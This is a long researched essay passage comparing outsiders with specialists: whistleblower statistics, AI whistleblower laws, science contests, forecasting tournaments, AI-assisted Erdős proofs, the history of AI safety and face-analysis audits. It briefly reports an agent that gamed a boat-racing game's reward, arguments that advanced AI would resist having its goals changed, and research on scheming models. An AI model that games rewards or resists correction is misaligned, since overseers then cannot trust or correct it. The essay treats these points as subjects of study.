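The number of reports alone can be misleading. The SEC received a record number of whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2024, but two people sent more than half of them. The figures below come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024).

| Fiscal year | All tips | Tips from the two people | Tips from everyone else |
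|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Under 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

Without those two people's tips, the total fell slightly in 2024 instead of surging, and rose a year later. The SEC does not publish the share of tips that prove correct. It paid awards to 48 people in 2025, but dividing 48 by the number of tips would not give that share, because awards come years after a tip and only when the penalties exceed $1 million.

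The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors and radioactive materials, publishes the outcomes of allegations in its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. It received 261 allegations in 2024, each typically containing one to three concerns. Over five years, it substantiated about 22 percent of the concerns about reactors and 47 percent of those about materials.

The rate for reactors is somewhat higher than the 13 percent for suspected cancer clusters and curl's usual 15 percent. Inside knowledge should not be credited with the whole difference, because each organisation decides for itself what counts as confirmed, and the nuclear figures also include concerns that companies reported about their own staff and some that the regulator's inspectors raised. The higher rate for materials may partly reflect easier checks. Some of those concerns come from consumers who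 see radioactive products, such as gunsights, for sale online, and an inspector can look up whether the seller has a licence.

An unconfirmed report can still be useful. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC File No. DI-24-000224* (2026) describes an FAA employee's disclosure that investigators did not substantiate but that still led the agency to make improvements. The department that oversees the accused agency investigates such disclosures, which is a reason for caution about the result. But these investigations sometimes find against the agency, as in 2018, when the FAA's own review confirmed a whistleblower's allegation that its inspectors had approved aircraft without reviewing critical safety information (Claims Journal, 2018).

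### What protects people who report

The most common protection is a ban on retaliation. An employee who loses a job for reporting a hazard can seek reinstatement or compensation, but has to prove the connection between the report and the job loss, often after years without a salary. Barnett's case had lasted seven years when he died. *For Advocates, Boeing Whistleblower Death Highlights Concerns with Retaliation and Protracted Legal Proceedings* (Coghe, 2024) reports that supporters of whistleblowers argue such delays are themselves a problem.

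The nuclear regulator's figures also show that few complaints of retaliation reach a finding. Only 41 percent of the complaints from reactor workers in 2024 set out enough facts to justify an investigation. By the end of April 2025 the regulator had upheld none of the 2024 complaints, though most of those that qualified were still open. Of the qualifying complaints it had closed, 83 percent ended because the worker withdrew after being offered mediation or an investigation. Some of these workers may have settled privately or given up, but the figures do not separate the two groups.

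Rewards, by contrast, can compensate whistleblowers for a lost career without requiring them to prove retaliation. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for reporting fraud against the government increased detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. But the payments are unpredictable. SEC awards fell from $255 million in 2024 to about $60 million in 2025, and the agency denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. A reward based on penalties would also pay nothing to someone like Boisjoly, who reports a danger before anyone has broken a rule.

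Confidential channels are meant to prevent retaliation by hiding who made a report, but they fail if the report reaches the people it concerns. Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator at Boeing's 737 factory, told the Senate subcommittee that he had used the company's internal system, Speak Up, to report an order to delete records of defective parts. He alleges that, after months without visible action, the company passed his report to the managers he was complaining about.

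Aviation also protects people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but the warning had not reached other airlines. Pilots were reluctant to report errors to the FAA, which could punish them, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

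Flying has become far safer since then, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from these reports. The system also suits a pilot who misheard an instruction better than an employee who accuses a manager. The pilot mainly fears the regulator, which can promise not to punish, but the employee mainly fears the employer, which has made no such promise.

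### AI companies and dangers that break no law

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within days, OpenAI dropped the condition and released most former employees from the promise.

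The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed. They argued mainly that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

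Aviation and nuclear power have less of this problem because they have detailed rules. Barnett could point to an approved procedure that his factory had violated. An AI researcher may believe that a new model gives dangerous help to people building weapons, but there may be no law against releasing it. That researcher is closer to Boisjoly's position, since no law set a minimum temperature for launching a shuttle.

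California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, partly closes this gap. It protects certain employees of companies that train the most powerful models when they report activities they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

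The act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices the same danger may not qualify. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It does not specifically protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

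In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened a secure channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. EU protection against retaliation for such reports was due to apply from August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a known danger may be a breach. A researcher who thinks the company's assessment is honest but mistaken has a weaker case.

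In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report violations of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employers could not use a contract to make employees give up these rights. Whistleblower Network News, which published Coghe, asks readers to petition Congress to pass the bill.

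These laws are too new to have a track record. Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of employees' reports. If the summaries include how many reports proved correct, they will allow the first comparison between AI companies and the nuclear industry.

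## Contests and forecasting tournaments: outsiders compared with specialists

Whistleblowers, security researchers and residents near a hazard all choose which claims to make. The share of their claims that prove correct therefore depends partly on how hard those claims were, and nobody knows how specialists would have answered the same questions. Contests avoid much of this difficulty because the organiser sets everyone the same problem and picks the winner using either a fixed rule or a judge who does not know the entrants' names. The organiser also has a record of the losing entries as well as the winning ones.

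### Problems that companies could not solve

InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly, began running science contests online in 2001. Its clients described a problem in two or three pages, stated what a solution had to achieve and offered a prize averaging about $30,000. Anyone could enter, and the client's scientists judged the entries blind. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 of these problems from 26 firms. The firms' own laboratories had already tried to solve most of them, in some cases for years.

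Of the 14,659 people who read at least one full problem description, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won a prize. The firms declared 49 problems (29.5 percent) solved. One firm could not explain an abnormality in its toxicology research, even after consulting outside specialists. A scientist trained in protein crystallography, the study of how protein molecules are arranged, solved it with methods common in her field.

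Each problem attracted about ten entries, or some 1,640 in all. Of these, 75 won, so the firms' judges read about 22 entries for every winner. Many of the losing entries may have been partly right, because the firms usually paid only for the best solution.

Jeppesen and Lakhani then asked the entrants how far the problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). They analysed 320 complete replies, including 39 from winners, and used data on more than 12,000 people who had read a problem to adjust for who had chosen to enter. Entrants whose expertise was further from the problem were more likely to win. Jeppesen and Lakhani reported 3.3 percent higher odds for each step on the scale, but their coefficients fit better with a 3.3 percentage point rise in the predicted chance of winning.

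The evidence is fairly weak on either reading. The simple correlation between distance and winning was only 0.09, and when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11). Effort was more clearly linked to success. Winners had spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, and the others 33. Women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani treat as outsiders to the scientific establishment, were also more likely to win, but only seven of the winners who replied were women.

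These outsiders were not amateurs, since 65 percent had a doctorate and another 19 percent had some other advanced degree. The average distance was 2.9, so a typical entrant was working just inside the boundary of a familiar field. People who felt very far from a problem probably never entered, and Jeppesen and Lakhani expect that beyond some distance, being an outsider would become a disadvantage. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, similarly concludes from three other studies that the most useful knowledge tends to be distinct from one's own but close to it. Almost three-quarters of the winners had adapted a solution that they or someone else had already developed, so their advantage was knowing a method the firm's scientists had not thought of using.

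The contests also do not show that outsiders are better than specialists, because specialists had already tried the problems. Suppose a firm's chemists solve 90 of 100 problems and physicists solve three of the remaining ten. The physicists' contribution is valuable, but they might have solved far fewer of the first 90 than the chemists did. Judges whose own approach had failed may also have favoured entries that looked different, as Jeppesen and Lakhani acknowledge. Lakhani joined InnoCentive's scientific advisory board after he and Jeppesen had finished the analysis.

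### A biology problem without the biology

Entrants can come from much more distant fields if somebody restates the problem in terms they understand. *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-week contest about the genes for antibodies. An immune cell assembles such a gene from shorter segments, adding, losing and changing some of the genetic letters. Researchers who sequence these genes need to work out which segments went into each one, and a single experiment can produce 100,000 sequences.

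The organisers removed any mention of biology from the task. Contestants received 100,000 strings of letters, each made by joining one string from each of three sets and then introducing errors. They had to write a program that recovered the three original strings. The organisers offered $6,000 in prizes on TopCoder, a website for programming contests. Of the 733 people who took part, 122 submitted a program. None was a computational biologist, and only five worked in research or the life sciences.

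Thirty of the 122 final programs were more accurate than MegaBLAST, a standard tool from the US National Institutes of Health, and 16 were more accurate than a program one of the organisers had written for the task. Eight identified about 80 percent of the segments correctly, which was close to the maximum possible because some sequences had lost the necessary information. The three fastest programs processed a million sequences in 16 seconds, while MegaBLAST took more than four hours.

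The contestants knew almost nothing about immunology, but many were skilled at the task that remained after the biology was removed from the problem. Nearly half were professionals and the rest were students. Nobody gave computational biologists the same two weeks, prize and scoring rule, so the contest compared outsiders with the specialists' existing software, not with the specialists themselves. Two of the people who reported the results worked for TopCoder.

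Insiders knew which problem mattered, stated it in general terms and built the test. They generated the sequences by computer so they would know the right answers, and they kept two of the three sets of test data secret. Without the secret data, a program could have earned a high score by fitting the quirks of the published examples. Lakhani and colleagues warn that contestants will look for, and probably exploit, any accidental pattern in the data that helps their score.

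### Do experts mark down new ideas?

A computer could score the antibody programs, but someone has to judge a research proposal before anyone knows whether it will work. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested how experts make this judgement. At an American medical school, they randomly assigned each of 142 researchers to score 15 of 150 short proposals, which produced 2,130 scores on a ten-point scale. Reviewers and proposal writers did not know each other's identities.

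Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the gap did not arise because the closest reviewers got worse proposals. Boudreau and colleagues think experts give lower scores because they notice more of a proposal's flaws. Using only the closest experts' scores would have moved the average proposal by 32 places in the ranking of 150.

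Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth scored markedly lower. This result is less secure than the one about distance, because researchers cannot randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else about it the same, and because the analysis covers only 689 of the scores. They used several checks to rule out other differences between proposals, but they could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

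The closest experts were not especially hard on the most novel proposals, which is evidence against outsiders' common suspicion that experts reject new ideas to protect their own work. It seems more likely that experts in general have trouble judging ideas that do not fit what they know. Blind review can stop a reviewer from dismissing someone for lacking a credential, but it does not help with this difficulty.

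### Outsiders who stay away

Contests provide evidence only about people who enter them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for scientists who might contribute to a field but normally stay out of it. They compared the narrow fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, while still active, with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive.

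After a death, the number of papers by the dead scientist's collaborators fell by about 21 percent relative to the comparison fields, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. That rise was largest, at about 38 percent, among papers that ended up in the top 1 percent for citations, while the number of rarely cited papers hardly changed. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in that field before, and they drew on different literature.

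Eminent scientists do not seem to have blocked outsiders directly. Only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award federal grants in the five years before they died, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The increase was larger after the deaths of the most cited and best-funded scientists, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

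The newcomers were scientists from other fields. Azoulay and colleagues used a roster of American medical school faculty to measure how much of an outsider each author was, so the people they classified were highly credentialed. Citations measure influence, not truth, and the new papers mostly added to existing ideas without overturning them. The study is still a reason to think that fields receive less outside criticism than they would benefit from, even when nobody is excluding critics.

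### Trained amateurs and experts as forecasters

Forecasting tournaments let people with no credentials in a subject compete with those who have them. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament on world events such as elections, wars and treaties. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year it named the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters". They mostly stayed ahead in later years, which luck alone would not explain. A short course in reasoning about probability made ordinary volunteers roughly 10 percent more accurate.

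The tournament used the Brier score to grade forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, this is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A person who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain that the event will happen.

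It is harder to say how the volunteers compared with professional intelligence analysts. The analysts made their forecasts in a separate, classified market. Some of the gap between the two groups could be due to differences in how the two projects combined individual forecasts.

In a later tournament, held in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with experts more directly by asking 169 of them about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to results AI systems later achieved.

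| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
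| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse. If each figure is treated as one person's forecast, the average Brier score on these four questions is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. All four questions depended on how quickly language models would improve, so a forecaster who was wrong about that would have been wrong on all of them, and they should not count as four separate failures.

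The experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters because they expect more of the technologies they work on, not because they understand their subject better. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, where they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

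Across all 38 questions, the skilled generalists and the experts were about equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring below roughly 97 percent of the tournament's participants if the scores followed a normal curve. Most amateurs would not have matched the experts, as the generalists who did were a small group with proven skill. Individually, even these skilled forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed current trends would continue. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it did not clearly beat the formula that extended trends.

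The tournament's organisers had hoped to learn whose views on the long-term risks deserved more trust. So far, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions has hardly correlated with how likely they think a catastrophe is by 2100. More questions will resolve in 2030.

### Amateurs with AI, and proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical problem can be as hard as any in science and still have a definite answer. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old in England with no advanced training in mathematics, gave ChatGPT one of the more than 1,000 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős collected, without knowing its history. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that ChatGPT needed only one prompt to prove a 60-year-old conjecture that professional mathematicians had failed to prove.

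The conjecture concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Each number n adds 1/(n log n) to the set's score, where log is the natural logarithm. Erdős guessed that if all the numbers are very large, the score cannot be much more than 1. Everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same few steps, but ChatGPT instead used a formula well known in related areas of mathematics. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said that the earlier researchers had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The InnoCentive winners had often succeeded in the same way, by bringing in a familiar method from elsewhere.

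Price's contribution was to try the problem and pass on the answer. His collaborator Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, realised that the answer was important and alerted experts. The original text was poorly written, and a specialist had to work out what it meant. Tao and Jared Lichtman, who had worked on the problem before, then produced a shorter version. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that Barreto also used software to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

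Price and Barreto had started in late 2025 by giving a free version of ChatGPT randomly chosen open Erdős problems. By February 2026 AI tools had helped with about 100 of the problems, at first by finding existing solutions to similar ones, according to Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026). Without a count of the wrong proofs people also obtained, we cannot tell from these successes how often an amateur with a chatbot is right.

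Computer checking makes that rate matter much less, because each check takes so little time. Suppose only one proof in 1,000 is correct. If a referee needs ten hours for each proof, checking them all takes 10,000 hours of mathematicians' time. If a computer needs one minute for each, it takes about 17 hours of computing. Only the proofs that pass then need a mathematician, who has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one Erdős asked about and decide whether the result is interesting.

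When people submit AI-written proofs in ordinary language, the burden on reviewers is as bad as it was for curl. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told Castelvecchi that such proofs can look convincing and that finding a mistake takes a long time. In February 2026, she and other specialists ran a trial called First Proof, in which anyone could submit AI-generated answers to questions from the specialists' own unpublished work. Participants had verified only one answer in Lean, and three months later it was still unclear whether some of the others were correct.

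Price needed only a subscription to a public model, but AI companies also have models that are not available to the public. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, a more important problem than Price's. On 1 August the company announced ten more mathematical results from another unreleased model, including solutions to three Erdős problems (Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026)). Amateurs can compete only while the tools they can access are good enough for the remaining problems.

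### Safety claims without a fixed test

In all these contests, someone else had already chosen the question and decided what would count as an answer. In safety, an outsider's main contribution is often noticing the question. Companies don't offer prizes for finding dangers they don't believe in, and officials in Flint would not have held a contest to measure lead in water they considered safe.

Some safety claims resemble contest entries, such as the lead readings in Flint or the flaws that bug bounties reward. But contests are much better at rewarding people who find particular flaws than at establishing that a product is safe. In the dispute over the Corvair, there was no standard for how a car should handle, and a prize would not have supplied one.

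A fixed test can also measure the wrong thing. The antibody contest's organisers worried that programs would exploit accidental patterns in the data, and a manufacturer that knows how a regulator will test its product can likewise exploit weaknesses in the test. A poor test in the contest would have led to a bad program, but a product that passes a poor safety test can hurt people before anyone discovers the problem.

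The risk of an AI catastrophe is especially hard to turn into a contest. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about it. The worried group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

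Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how informative the answer to such a question would have to be. Moving a worried expert from a 20 percent chance of catastrophe (odds of 0.25 to 1) to the sceptics' 0.12 percent (about 0.0012 to 1) would take evidence about 200 times as likely if no catastrophe were coming as if one were. A result on an AI benchmark is very unlikely to be that informative. Several independent pieces of evidence could add up to that much, but forecasts about AI tend to go wrong together, as they did in 2022.

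## The history of AI safety as a field begun by outsiders

Writers and established scientists had long warned that machines might escape human control, but outsiders were the first to work on the problem full-time. They started the field of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Other kinds of AI safety research have different origins. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety partly to safety engineering and the ethics of technology. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, found work on many risks besides human extinction.

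### Wiener, Good and the early warnings

Norbert Wiener was a professor of mathematics at MIT. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that machines can only produce what people have put into them. He wrote that this belief had led many people to dismiss the nineteenth-century writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Checkers programs could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. Speed especially worried him, because a machine may finish acting before anyone understands what it is doing. He therefore argued that people who start such a machine should make sure its purpose is the one they "really desire". His example was a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold stock.

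The British mathematician I. J. Good made a different argument in 1965, when he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo notes that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition.

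According to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Good called in 1970 for an association to consider the implications and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. An organisation devoted to the problem appeared only about 30 years after his call, and its founder was not an established scientist.

### An institute outside the universities

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not attend high school or university. In 2000, when he was about 20, he founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI (2024), it originally aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When he looked into how to give a machine good goals, he decided that this assumption was completely wrong. MIRI turned to alignment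 around 2003.

Much of the early discussion took place online, first on a mailing list for people enthusiastic about future technology and later on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started in 2009. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was also on the mailing list, published a thought experiment in 2003 about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people, without malice. Bostrom was an outsider to computer science, but he had a doctorate and soon ran an institute at Oxford.

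Machine-learning researchers began to work on AI safety after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, founded a research centre on the subject at Berkeley in 2016. That year researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which restated some of the field's worries as questions that experiments could test. One was how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when that would let it clean faster.

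AI safety drew public attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

### Early claims and what happened

The outsiders were right that AI would become very important, at a time when few people in universities were preparing for it. Many of their more specific predictions were wrong. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, collected several of Yudkowsky's in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). The table lists some of them alongside older claims by Wiener and Good.

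| Claim | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960: learning machines will develop strategies their designers did not foresee | This has happened repeatedly. In 2016 an OpenAI program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race |
| Good, 1965: machines will design better machines, causing an intelligence explosion | AI systems do a growing share of AI companies' research, but they have not left human intelligence far behind |
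| Yudkowsky, 1999: nanotechnology able to destroy the planet will probably arrive by 2010 | It has not arrived |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: his institute's AI will surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | The institute never built such an AI |
| Yudkowsky, 2008: a small team with new insights and little computing power will probably make the breakthrough | Large companies built the leading systems with enormous amounts of data and computing power |
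| Yudkowsky, from the 2000s: superhuman AI will probably cause human extinction unless people solve alignment first | Nobody can test this yet |

Garfinkel chose these predictions by Yudkowsky because they had turned out badly, and he wrote that a full review would make Yudkowsky's record look better. His list is therefore another example of selecting on the outcome. It shows that Yudkowsky was sometimes far too confident, but not how often. Garfinkel thought that misaligned AI deserved extremely serious attention, but that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who was clever and had spent a long time on the question.

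The 2008 prediction, which Yudkowsky made in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, matters most for safety. He suggested that an AI might multiply the world's economic output by 10²⁰ in little more than a week. If a few programmers in a basement could build such a system, regulators would have nobody to inspect and researchers would have no weaker systems to practise on. Companies that need vast data centres are much easier to find, and they have released a long series of weaker models that outsiders can test. Hanson put more weight on data and computing power, which fits the record better, but he did not foresee modern machine learning either. Yudkowsky maintains that events have mostly supported his side of the debate.

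### The mathematical programme

From 2013 MIRI focused on "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. Nobody knew how future AI would work, so its researchers looked for principles that might apply to any highly capable machine.

Their best-known result, published in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and sets the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The researchers proved that such prices would eventually become very reliable, but the method is far too slow to use in practice. Other mathematicians could check the proof, but not whether the theorem would make any future AI safer.

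MIRI also relied on coherence arguments, which start from an older theorem about rational choice. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it owns A, it will pay a penny to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, ending up with A again but three pennies poorer. A machine that avoids every loss of this kind must, under the theorem's assumptions, act as if it were maximising a numerical score. From this, some people concluded that advanced AI would pursue its goals relentlessly and resist anyone who tried to change them.

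Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that almost any behaviour maximises some score. A machine that never moves, for example, maximises a score that gives a point for staying still and nothing for moving. One therefore cannot conclude from the theorem that a machine will seek power without also knowing what kind of score it maximises. Garfinkel found the objection convincing but was unsure how many alignment researchers agreed.

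In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new programme with more engineering. Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed". The older mathematical work continued on a small scale. MIRI (2024) later judged both in its end-of-year update, writing that alignment research, at the institute and elsewhere, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. It now campaigns for governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

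Some people close to MIRI disagreed with the change. One employee wrote in a note to the announcement that research was still what the institute did best. A reader commented that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and that many of them made the same assumptions. If that is right, their failure is weak evidence that the problem cannot be solved in time.

Other specialists criticised the method itself. The research organisation FAR.AI published *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. The mistakes they most often said the field had made included relying too much on theory and being too insular, and many criticised MIRI. All of them took the risk of an existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, so they were not hostile to the field. But nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so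 the institute could not reply.

### Whether it helped to be outside

Supporters argue that outsiders pursued the problem because they had no academic career to lose. According to *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the field began outside universities because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. David Krueger, a professor of AI, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". A young researcher who wanted a permanent post had good reason to choose another subject.

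But Wiener and Good both had careers, and they noticed the danger decades before Yudkowsky. They may have been eminent enough to speculate without risking those careers. Neither made the problem his main work, though, so having no career at stake better explains who kept working on it than who noticed it.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky goes further and argues that a major charitable funder and its allies at Oxford were worse than he was at estimating when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and that their estimates determined who received money. The 2022 forecasting tournament is some evidence that respected forecasters were too cautious, since both groups of participants badly underestimated AI progress. But Yudkowsky's own early predictions put advanced AI much too soon, and nobody can yet check his estimates of the danger.

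Critics think the outsiders built a closed community. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a community held together by its own forums, career advice, forecasts and prizes. Transformer reports that the same few donors fund many of the community's organisations, and that researchers often publish on forums because even a fast conference takes about three months to review a paper. Transformer's own main funder is one of those donors, Coefficient Giving.

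A group like this may see what it expects to see. In a paper described by Transformer, critics compare recent studies of "scheming" AI with research from about 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language. They argue that in both fields, a small group of enthusiasts tended to read too much into what its subjects did. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers publish their evidence in a form that outsiders can challenge. These criticisms are good reasons to check the field's claims carefully, but they do not show that any particular claim is false.

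The early outsiders' ideas are now common inside AI companies. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), every participant from a leading company took seriously the possibility that AI would rapidly improve itself, while academics were more sceptical. Company staff see the newest systems first, so their opinion deserves weight. But some of them said that strong believers often leave universities to join the companies, which would produce the same pattern even if the believers were wrong.

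The early field may also have made AI arrive sooner. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai, who took part in the early debates, criticises MIRI's plan of about 2013 to build a world-changing AI itself. A comment on the essay discusses an account in which Shane Legg learned of the idea of general AI from a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind ten years later, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. The commenter doubts that MIRI's plan sped up the race much, but the case is stronger for the talk and the introduction. Other people were also trying to build general AI, so nobody can say how much later DeepMind or a similar company would have started without the talk and the introduction.

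### The face-analysis audits

Other outsiders studied AI systems that companies were already selling. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, began testing face-analysis software in 2016 after such software had trouble detecting her own face. She published the results in 2018 with Timnit Gebru, a researcher at Microsoft. Both had technical training, but neither worked on the products they tested.

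Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used 1,270 photographs of politicians from three African and three Nordic countries to test how well software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii classified people as male or female. Overall accuracy was 87.9 percent for IBM, 90 percent for Megvii and 93.7 percent for Microsoft, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*. But all three did worst on women with darker skin. Buolamwini told the companies about the results.

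Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7 percent | 17.0 percent |
| Megvii | 34.5 percent | 4.1 percent |
| Microsoft | 20.8 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 percent |
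| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 percent |

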